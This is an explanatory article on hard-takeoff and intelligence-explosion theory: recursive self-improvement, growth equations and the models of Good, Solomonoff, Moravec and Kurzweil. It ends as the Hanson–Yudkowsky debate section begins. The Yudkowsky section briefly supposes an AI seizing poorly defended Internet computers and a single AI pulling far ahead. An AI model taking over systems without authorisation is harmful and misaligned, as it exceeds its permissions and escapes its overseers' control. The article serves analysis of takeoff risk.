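# Hard takeoff and the intelligence explosion: the classic mechanisms and how quantitative models treat them

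## What a hard takeoff is

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical period, lasting days to months, in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability at research to far above it. The argument is that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that does such work better than people can design a better machine than people could. The new machine can do the same, and if each round brings enough improvement quickly enough, ability rises very fast. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave this argument its classic form in 1965 and called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

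The early theorists based their case for a hard takeoff on three mechanisms. The first is self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The second is better software, which could get far more intelligence out of existing computers, so that progress would not have to wait for new chips. The third is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects by machines that place molecules precisely and can copy themselves. A very intelligent system could use it to turn its designs into physical power. A person can accept some of these mechanisms and reject others, since an AI might, for example, improve its own software for months without building anything.

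### Four claims that share a name

The feedback process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but writers use the term differently. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected about thirty publications from 1965 onwards and found that most of the terms in this field were used only by the person who coined them. In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill sort the current uses of RSI. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that designs its own successor with full autonomy. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the broadest definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*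 (Ord, 2026), counting every case in which AI contributes to better AI, even if people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out. This broad definition is convenient because it leaves open whether progress accelerates.

Four separate claims sit under the label. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a definition for each.

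The weakest claim is that AI helps with AI research. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies arguably have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time. Evidence that engineers at an AI company use AI every day therefore shows very little on its own, because the implications depend on how strong the loop is.

A stronger claim is that AI can do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues call this "R&D automatability" and require that AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. A system that matched a research team for a hundred times the team's salary would not qualify. Even if a company could automate its research, regulation or slow adoption might keep people in their jobs.

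A still stronger claim is that AI progress sustains its own acceleration, so that it keeps speeding up even when everything outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers and the stock of computing power, stays the same. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed staff and fixed chips, and the efficiency of its algorithms rises by 10%. If further improvements then arrive more than 10% faster, the percentage growth rate goes up, and the next gain raises it again. If they arrive only 5% faster, the laboratory still improves more quickly in absolute terms, but each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last. Economists call this responsiveness an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself only if the elasticity is above 1, and a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts present-day feedback below that threshold.

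Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reject the inference from full automation to acceleration. Ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, or a scarce input, such as computing power for experiments, may hold back the whole process. Full automation is not strictly necessary either. Their definition holds the number of human researchers constant rather than setting it to zero, and in their baseline model people and AI systems both contribute to better algorithms, so a laboratory where people still did part of the work could in principle cross the threshold.

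The last claim is that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues are unusually strict in reserving "intelligence explosion" for this. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whom Cunningham quotes in the survey, describe a "software intelligence explosion", driven by better algorithms alone, as several years of AI progress in one year. Muehlhauser (2012) required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. The term ordinarily means that AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, whether or not the mathematics includes an infinity.

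The looser senses allow some dramatic cases that the strict one excludes. Ord imagines AI that speeds research up to ten times its old pace and then leaves it there. Each year then brings a decade's worth of progress, but the curve keeps its shape and progress does not keep accelerating. Someone who denies that an intelligence explosion is coming may be denying only that progress will go to infinity, while still fully expecting a decade's worth of progress in a year.

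### Speed and suddenness

*AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used three categories in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. The exact cutoff matters very little as long as people who disagree about a hard takeoff are using the same one.

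The same LessWrong entry adds to the confusion by describing a hard takeoff as abrupt and local as well as fast. Abruptness is whether ability jumps between one system and the next, while speed is how long the whole takeoff takes. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats the two separately, since a fast takeoff can be continuous and a slow one can contain jumps. For example, a hundred small improvements over ten weeks would be a hard but smooth takeoff, while one large jump followed by fifteen years of work before the next would be soft but abrupt.

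The vocabulary has made this worse. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. This is mostly a test of smoothness. It doesn't limit how fast growth can be afterwards, so output could go on to double in a few months. "Slow" in this literature has therefore often meant "gradual". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a gradual takeoff may well be faster in calendar time than a sharp one. If progress is smooth, AI systems contribute to AI development throughout, whereas a sharp jump suggests that nobody applied AI seriously to AI development until near the end. The argument is informal and supports only a weak expectation, but it is enough to show that evidence of gradual progress is poor evidence against a hard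 takeoff.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The simplest mathematical form of the argument is a single equation:

dA/dt = k·A^p

A is the level of AI ability or technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p (some papers write r) determines how strongly present ability affects further progress. The A on the right-hand side represents self-improvement. The size of the gains available from software is implicit in k, p and the choice of what A measures. The equation leaves out nanotechnology, since it has no terms for matter, factories or construction time.

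Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, used bonds to explain how feedback changes growth. An investor who keeps the interest as cash grows richer linearly, by the same sum each year. One who uses the interest to buy more bonds grows richer exponentially, because income is now proportional to holdings. This is the case p = 1. An exponent above 1 would correspond to a bond whose interest rate rises as the holding grows.

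Let A and k both equal 1 at the start. The equation then has these solutions:

- for p = 1/2, A = (1 + t/2)²
- for p = 1, A = e^t
- for p = 2, A = 1/(1 − t)

The last comes from dividing both sides by A² and integrating, which gives 1 − 1/A = t.

| Time t | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |

With p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 units, and this constant doubling time defines exponential growth. With p = 1/2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With p = 2, the first doubling takes half a unit, the next a quarter and the next an eighth. Infinitely many such intervals add up to one unit, so the curve rises past every finite value before t = 1. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the time at which the formula stops having a finite value a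 finite-time singularity. The curve rises smoothly, without a jump, which is one more reason to distinguish speed from suddenness.

Every exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but it may be far off. If A starts at 1, the singularity occurs at t = 1/((p − 1)·k). With k = 1, that is t = 1 for an exponent of 2 and t = 10 for an exponent of 1.1. The constant k matters just as much, because it sets the time scale. For p = 2, the climb from A = 10 to A = 100 takes about 33 days if k is 1 per year and nine years if k is 1 per century. Hyperbolic growth is therefore compatible with a soft takeoff, and anyone who argues for a hard one needs to estimate both k and p.

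In this equation, p is the elasticity that determines whether acceleration sustains itself, and any value above 1 produces both acceleration and a singularity. Ord shows that the two occur together only because the equation uses a power of A. If the right-hand side is A·log A instead, the percentage growth rate still rises forever, but A stays finite at every date. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and about 1.1 million at t = 3. So if an AI company saw monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, it would have evidence of faster-than-exponential growth but no particular evidence of a singularity.

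### What the infinity means

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects A to become infinite, and Yudkowsky disclaimed the idea in 2008 while arguing for a hard takeoff. Physical growth runs into limits, and exponential growth usually turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve. Hyperbolic growth would presumably flatten too. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, and the information missing from the training data. The time needed for each round of improvement might stop shrinking well before growth reaches any of these limits.

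The exponent's importance therefore depends on the range of ability over which the curve fits. Suppose that ability can rise only threefold before it meets a ceiling. If we ignore any slowdown near the ceiling, the curve for p = 2 reaches it at t = 0.67, the exponential at 1.1 and the curve for p = 1/2 at about 1.5, so the exponent makes little difference. With room for a thousandfold rise, the times are 1.0, 6.9 and 61, and the exponent largely determines how long the rise takes. As Ord points out, a hyperbola that fits well for only a short time may still fit across many orders of magnitude of capability, because so much of the rise happens at the end.

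The exponent can also change as A grows. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the feedback exceeds the threshold for a while and then weakens. One of their examples is low-level code that already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency. AI may improve it very quickly, but can at most double its efficiency. If AI speeds up only that part of the work, the other parts soon limit overall progress.

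The choice of A also affects what a singularity would mean. Suppose A is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable on a certain kind of task, A goes to infinity, but only because the share of correct answers has reached 100%. Ord compares this to a singularity in physics that disappears under a change of coordinates. The choice of scale can also affect whether progress counts as exponential or faster than exponential, since exponential growth in A is a straight line in the logarithm of A. Taking the logarithm doesn't remove a singularity, however, because when a quantity grows without bound, its logarithm does too.

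This makes it hard to tell from measurements whether a singularity is coming. At t = 0.5, halfway to the singularity, the three curves in the table are at 1.6, 1.6 and 2, and real measures of AI ability could be too noisy to distinguish them. Even exact data would not be enough, since returns can strengthen or weaken later. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, returns over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out a coming singularity. An elasticity above 1 over some range is still evidence for one. Other relevant evidence includes how that elasticity changes as AI improves and how far the time for each round can fall.

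## Good's argument and the first equations, 1965 to 2003

Good first described the explosion in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Once somebody had designed a machine that was "good enough", he argued, people could set it to designing a better one, and an explosion would "clearly" follow. The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Much of that paper is about how the brain might store memory and meaning, because Good thought that the designers of such a machine would first have to understand the brain or human thought better. The argument for the explosion takes only a few sentences. Written out in steps, it is:

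1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. A better machine is also a better designer, so it can design a better machine in its turn.
5. Each designer improves its successor by enough, and quickly enough, for the gains to build up.
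6. Intelligence therefore rises explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good gave steps 1 to 3 and the conclusion. As Ord points out, the repetition in step 4 is only implicit in his text. Step 5 is missing, and the earlier steps don't imply it. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 20% better, which designs one that is 10% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good said it would, yet even an endless line of successors would stay less than 46% better than the first machine. The gains could also hold steady at 20% while each new design took twice as long as the one before, in which case progress would keep slowing down forever.

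Good's definition also has a smaller gap, because it compares the machine with any one person, while designing computers takes thousands of people. A machine somewhat better than the best engineer might still be a worse designer than the whole industry. Good's requirement that the machine "far surpass" any person may cover the difference. The early equations handled this more directly by counting the combined research of people and machines.

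### Vinge on speed and dates

Good's argument has no timetable, although he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that intelligences greater than ours would make progress much more rapid, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He suggested that the human era could be over within a month or two of the first such intelligence, or even within a day or two, which would be a hard takeoff by any of the usual definitions.

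Vinge supported this speed with an analogy. Natural selection must test solutions in the world, one generation at a time, whereas people can imagine what would happen and discard most bad ideas without acting on them. He expected machines that ran such simulations much faster to leave us as far behind as we left the animals. The analogy suggests that a new way of solving problems can be thousands of times faster than an old one. It is weaker evidence for the shortening time scale, because it describes one large gain in speed, and people did not go on to produce a series of ever more intelligent successors.

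Vinge said that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave explicit years because AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results "in thirty years". He based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said the forecast might fail if people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Hardware progress would then level off early in the 2000s, and the world would have very powerful computers that never "woke up".

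Sandberg (2009) observes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that Vinge wrote down no equation. He suggests that the natural way to formalise Vinge's essay is as exponential growth in which new technology shortens the doubling time. How much the doubling time shrinks then determines whether growth reaches a singularity or only keeps accelerating.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

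Eight years before Vinge's essay, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already published a model of this kind. It concerns Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power that a dollar buys. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose that AI systems do all the research behind Moore's law, and that the next doubling takes them two years. They then run on computers that are twice as fast, so they do the same amount of research in one year. The doubling after that takes six months. The total time is

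2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and infinitely many doublings fit into it. If the researchers could use each small gain at once, without waiting for a full doubling, the time would fall to about 2.9 years.

This series makes Good's missing step precise. The halving depends on every doubling needing the same amount of research. Let each doubling instead need g times as much research as the one before. The researchers are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes g/2 times as long as the last:

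| g | Time for successive doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | singularity after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | singularity after 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 … | progress slows down |

Research can therefore get harder without stopping the acceleration, as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. Whether this holds for chips, or for anything else, is an empirical question.

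Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) models the process more carefully than the series does, since it keeps people in the model and includes the cost of computers. The model starts when the AI systems in use could match the whole community of computer scientists. Solomonoff reasoned that this would happen perhaps ten years after the first machine with human-level ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Training that first machine would be very expensive, but its owners could cheaply copy what it had learned into other machines.

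Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI. Solomonoff's two equations are

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = a·c

In the top equation, money buys artificial researchers, and the same amount buys more of them as computers get cheaper. In the other, the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose a = 0.1733 so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years, which was his estimate of the pace at the time.

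To combine them, note that dx/dt = a·c·x and that R·x is the same thing as dc/dt. So R·dx/dt = a·c·dc/dt, and integrating from the start gives R·(x − 1) = a·(c² − 1)/2. Putting this back into the top equation gives

dc/dt = R + a·(c² − 1)/2

The square of c makes the growth hyperbolic. The size of the community enters the equation twice because researchers make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers allow more researchers. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a definite date.

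R = 1 means that a year's spending, at starting prices, would buy the equivalent of the human community. Solomonoff gave singularity times of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Integrating the equation exactly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the singularity take less than five times as long, because falling prices soon matter more than the budget.

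Solomonoff thought R = 0.1 was realistic. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of Moore's law would reduce that to $100 million by about 2025, and spending $10 million a year would then lead to the "infinity point" about eleven years later. With these numbers, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold. The next tenfold increase takes about a year, and the one after that takes 38 days.

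He did not take the infinity literally. He thought the doubtful part of his equations was the assumption that the cost of computing would fall forever. Its fall so far had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee enough new technologies to lower the cost by several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he had only his faith that the past trend would continue. He was prepared to defend a hundredfold increase in research capacity over the eleven years, which is a soft takeoff by the definitions used here.

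### How little speed-up is enough

The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to know how strong the feedback has to be. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that the speed of computers, V, depends on the world's knowledge, W, as V = exp(W), so each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. For example, if a new algorithm halves the computation that a task needs and a better circuit doubles the number of components in a given space, the two together make the computer four times as good.

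If people add knowledge (W) at a steady rate, then W = t and computer speed (V) grows as V = e^t, which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all of the research at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t for negative t, with a singularity at t = 0. Moravec thought it most realistic to add the two contributions, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. This gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

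| Time t | Speed with people alone | Speed with people and computers |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| −0.01 | 0.99 | 99.5 |

At t = −3 computers contribute very little. They contribute as much as people when V = 1, at t = −0.69, and the singularity comes exactly one doubling time later, measured at the rate people alone would achieve. If people alone would double the speed of computers every two years, the singularity would come two years after the point of equal contribution. Moravec scaled away all the constants, so the equation gives no date for that point.

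He called the assumption V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge makes some old knowledge obsolete and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes computing power. So he weakened the link between V and W and found, to his surprise, that the singularity was hard to get rid of. It still occurs if V is the exponential of the fourth root of W, or if V = W², which would hold if both the speed of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge. Growth becomes exponential only at V = W. In terms of the series above, g is 1 for V = exp(W), about 1.4 for V = W² and 2 for V = W.

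Ord restates this in terms of successive generations of machines, assuming that each generation takes the same amount of thinking to design. A machine ten times as fast then designs its successor in a tenth of the time. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the generations take 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … units of time. This sum grows without limit, but so slowly that a million generations take only about 14 units. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the sum is 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, so infinitely many generations fit into that time.

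The difference between these cases is tiny in practice. Around the hundredth generation, a machine needs to be only about 2% faster than its predecessor for the singularity to occur, whereas a 1% improvement gives only exponential growth. In Solomonoff's series, every generation improves by 100%.

Moravec located the boundary more exactly in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He tried functions that rise faster than x but more slowly than x^p for any p above 1. The equation dx/dt = x·(1 + log x), a close relative of A·log A, has no singularity, but squaring the bracketed term produces one at t = 1. At t = 0.5, x is 1.9 in the original equation and 2.7 in the squared version. At t = 0.9, the values are 4.3 and about 8,100. Moravec also tried functions between these two, using logarithms of logarithms, and kept finding that slightly strengthening the last factor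 restored the singularity.

This is a strong result about the link between knowledge and speed, but it assumes that doubling computing power always doubles the rate at which knowledge is produced. In a mailing-list exchange headed *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney doubted this assumption. He expected diminishing returns, along with losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another participant thought it a more serious problem that such exercises were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

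### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used almost the same variables as Moravec and reached a different answer. His equations are in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed. This is Moravec's borderline case V = W, so knowledge grows exponentially.

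Kurzweil believed that the historical record was steeper than that. By his count, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote. He explained this by the resources spent on computing, N, which also grow exponentially. The rate of progress is then proportional to N·W, and the solution has the form

W = exp(C·e^(b·t))

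where b is the growth rate of N and C is a constant. This is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, and it has no singularity.

Sandberg questions why resources should grow at a steady rate regardless of technology. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. Kurzweil's model has no singularity largely because it omits this feedback. Sandberg writes that "any positive feedback" from knowledge to resources would bring back the singularity, which is slightly too strong. If resources N grew only with the logarithm of knowledge W, progress would be proportional to W·log W, and there would be no singularity. But N proportional to even the tenth root of W would produce one.

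In a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, he also derived the double exponential in another way. He argued that the value of a network such as the Internet is proportional to n·log n, where n is the number of users. When the network doubles, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each rises only a little. If knowledge (W) benefits from its own size in the same way, its growth rate is proportional to W + W·log W, and the solution is again a double exponential.

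Kurzweil preferred this form to Moravec's for three reasons. He found an exponent above 1 hard to justify in theory, he thought the data already fitted a double exponential, and he could not imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. The last reason is the weakest, because a double exponential also passes every finite limit, only somewhat later. Finite resources mean that growth must eventually slow, but they don't determine which curve it follows before then. The theoretical difficulty is real, but Moravec's V = W² offers one answer, since knowledge could make computers both faster and more numerous. The value of a network to its users is also a rather distant analogy for the rate at which knowledge produces more knowledge.

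The progress he forecast was also slow by the standards of a hard takeoff. He expected a thousand dollars to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of ten billion human brains around 2049, 26 years later.

### Faster chips in place of smarter machines

In all these models, self-improvement works mainly through hardware. Better chips allow more research, which leads to better chips. Moravec and Kurzweil included algorithms among the things that make computers more effective but gave software no equation of its own, and Solomonoff counted only computing power per dollar. None of them included manufacturing, so in their models a new chip is available as soon as someone thinks of it.

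| | Labour | Capital | Research needed for each further doubling of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | a fixed number of people, plus AI | constant spending on AI computers; factories are free | stays the same |
| Moravec | people, computers or both | none, though the number of computers grows in one version | from no increase to twice as much, depending on the version |
| Kurzweil | computers only | spending that grows exponentially by itself | twice as much each time |

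None of the equations includes a physical limit. Ord lists the conditions needed for the loop to work as Solomonoff described it. Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and capital to keep going. Long before chips reach the limits of physics, practical constraints also limit how quickly a factory can bring a new generation of them into production, especially when it needs a new method.

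A floor of this kind changes the outcome even if the researchers are infinitely fast. If no generation of chips can take less than six months, the doublings in the series take 2, 1, ½, ½, ½ … years, and growth becomes exponential after the third year. Ten years would still bring 16 doublings, a factor of about 65,000, compared with five doublings and a factor of 32 at the old pace. So the time it takes to make chips can rule out the singularity while leaving most of the practical concern in place.

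The other simplification is that these equations don't model gains in intelligence. Good had written about intelligence, and in the same paper he distinguished the machine's advantage in speed from people's advantage in imagination. Solomonoff replaced intelligence with the number of researchers, and Moravec and Kurzweil replaced it with computing speed. This makes the problem easier to handle, since there is no agreed unit of intelligence, but the models then describe what Ord calls a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

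Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He thought the difference was profound, and doubted that a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight in a thousand years of thinking. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity of one person would do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share everything they knew, whereas human colleagues have to put their ideas into words.

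If so, counting researchers underestimates what the machines could do. Ord similarly treats models of this type as something like a lower bound, because AI systems that can make themselves cheaper or faster could also work on becoming more intelligent. For the models of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil, this holds only if the hardware gains are available. These models leave out factories and the rising cost of research, which biases them toward overstating progress.

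## Self-rewriting AI and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 1996 to 2008

In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked, as Solomonoff had, what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. By 2008 he called the question "horrifyingly naive" and thought hardware was in some ways the least interesting part of the process. He had become more interested in a program that could improve its own way of thinking.

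Yudkowsky called such a program a "seed AI". It understands its own design and can rewrite it, and the rewritten version is better at the next rewrite. It doesn't have to start out as intelligent as a person. Programmers do nearly all the work at first, and the explosion begins only when the program's own improvements are large enough to lead to further ones. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to have a natural advantage over people at programming, because people have no sense organ for code. He compared a human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex, who has to work out a picture pixel by pixel.

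In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky predicted that a single AI would pull far ahead of everything else in weeks or hours. Unlike most critics, who doubted the speed, Hanson mainly doubted that the takeoff would happen in one place.

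### Cascades, cycles and insight

Yudkowsky thought that several different things could make an AI's progress uneven and sudden. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, described three of them.

A cascade is a chain in which one advance makes a different one possible. Farming led to regular trade, which led to debt records and then to writing. Farming also fed cities, where a person could spend a lifetime on one subject. Yudkowsky suspected that writing and specialisation did more for the growth of knowledge than the larger population did. A cascade can look like a jump from a distance, even when the effort behind it is constant, because several easy steps happen to follow one another. Yudkowsky admitted that predicting which advances will set one off is very difficult.

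A cycle is a cascade that repeats the same step. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place and the control rod far enough out, k was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

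If each splitting causes an average of k = 0.9994 further splittings, one splitting leads to about 1,700 in total and the chain dies out. At the slightly higher k = 1.0006, the chain keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky suggested asking the same question about AI, namely how many further improvements each improvement sets off on average. He warned that the analogy is inexact, because a program can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time.

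The reactor's growth rate also depended on the length of a generation, which k does not measure. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction needs about 1,150 generations to double, and it doubled in two minutes only because each generation took about a tenth of a second. If each generation had taken a year, doubling would have taken more than a thousand years. A constant k above 1 gives only exponential growth if the generation length is also constant. For growth to be faster than exponential, k has to rise or the generations have to get shorter.

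An insight is abstract knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did. One insight can lead to others, but insights don't cycle, since nobody can repeat Newton's work and get a calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky expected the most important jump to come when an AI could develop AI theory as human researchers do, as well as rewrite its own code. He also listed "magic", meaning methods that nobody less intelligent would have foreseen. This adds little to the argument for sudden gains, because unforeseen obstacles are just as possible.

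### What recursion adds

Yudkowsky gave most weight to recursion. People also use their inventions to invent more, so he separated the levels at which improvement can happen to explain why an AI improving itself would be different.

| Level | In people | In a self-rewriting AI |
|---|---|---|
| What designs the mind | natural selection | the AI itself |
| The machinery of thought | the brain's circuits | the AI's algorithms |
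| Ways of finding things out | the scientific method | methods it learns or invents |
| Knowledge | the theory of gravity | what it knows about computing |
| Particular problems | designing a bridge | designing a better memory |

In human history, all the rapid change has been in the lower three rows. Science and technology have transformed the world but have hardly changed the brain that produces them. Suppose somebody asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and recalling memories. This is an ordinary problem, but if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one. The answer in the bottom row then changes the machinery in the second row, which improves everything the AI does afterwards, including its work on the next improvement.

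Hanson's counterexample was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat the process. His group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Despite this strong start, the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

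Yudkowsky replied that the computer mouse isn't recursive enough. It might make a person 10% better at some kinds of work, but much of the work of improving computers doesn't involve a mouse. He said the result would have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson thought 10% was far too low for the effect of computers on office work. Yudkowsky answered that only gains that go into making better tools matter. The distinction is fair, but it makes the difference between tools and minds one of degree. A tool that sped up every part of AI research would start the same process without rewriting anybody's mind.

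A program can work on itself without setting off an intelligence explosion. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and it can process its own code. Yudkowsky supposed that this makes the compiler 20% faster, which gives it time to find a few more savings. Even on generous assumptions, the total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never passes 25%.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO around 1980. It worked with rules of thumb called heuristics, some of which could create new heuristics or change existing ones, including themselves. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It designed circuits, and it designed fleets that won a championship in the war game Traveller. Yudkowsky considered its self-improvement loop more closed than any before it. But its improvements led to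 fewer and fewer new ones, even with Lenat helping to weed out bad heuristics, and it stalled. A system can therefore modify itself and still barely improve, so the case for a hard takeoff has to rest on how good the system is at finding improvements.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence that intelligence itself brings large returns. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by his figure, and separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. The difference in what the two species can do is much larger than these differences in size.

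The firmer of his two conclusions is that natural selection did not meet steeply diminishing returns on the way to the human brain. If it had, each step toward human intelligence should have taken far longer than the last, or needed vastly more brain tissue or many more genes. Natural selection produced these improvements at a roughly steady or increasing rate without any foresight, so a search guided by some understanding of the goal should presumably do better.

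The other conclusion is that there may be a threshold at which a few last changes turn a fairly good mind into an enormously more powerful one. Yudkowsky said the evidence only "lightly" suggests this. A few million years is long enough for many separate adaptations, so the gap could have come from a long cascade of them.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees is also an imperfect measure of intelligence, because people inherit the discoveries of earlier generations. A human who grew up without language or tools would not build a spacecraft. Part of the gap may therefore come from a modest change that let our ancestors pass on what they learned, after which knowledge built up over thousands of generations. Paul Christiano later argued that natural selection had not been favoring technological ability in chimpanzees, so a small change in what it favored could bring a huge gain there. AI companies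 already try to make their systems useful, so in his view they are less likely to have missed such an easy gain.

The evidence also stops at the human level. Returns did not diminish between apes and people, which makes it less likely that they start to diminish immediately above us, but this doesn't show how far above us the pattern continues.

### Why Yudkowsky expected all or nothing

Yudkowsky combined these arguments into a prediction that self-improvement would either stall or explode. He argued that constant evolutionary pressure had produced steady or accelerating progress in brains, while unchanging brains had produced exponential or slightly faster progress in technology. If an AI could use its thinking to improve itself, he saw no reason to expect a pace comfortable for humans. Such a soft takeoff would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", and he compared it to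 a narrow keyhole.

His own example of reinvested bond interest doesn't support this. Reinvested interest grows exponentially at any rate, so a soft takeoff needs only a low rate, not a delicate balance.

When a reader pressed him on this, Yudkowsky answered that human timescales occupy only a small part of the range of possible speeds, so we should expect an AI to be either much slower or much faster than people. This reasoning depends on the speed being a random draw from that range. But a takeoff begins when AI takes over research from people, and at that point the two must be working at roughly comparable speeds. Progress can accelerate from there, but how quickly depends on the returns to further research, the step missing from Good's argument.

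Yudkowsky did not think mathematics could settle the matter. He expected real progress to include bottlenecks, insights and sudden windfalls, such as an AI taking over poorly defended computers on the Internet, and he thought feedback would magnify every irregularity. He therefore made only the qualitative prediction that takeoff would be hard. These irregularities make it reasonable to distrust a smooth curve, but they also make it harder to know that the takeoff will be hard.

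### Hanson's case against a single winner

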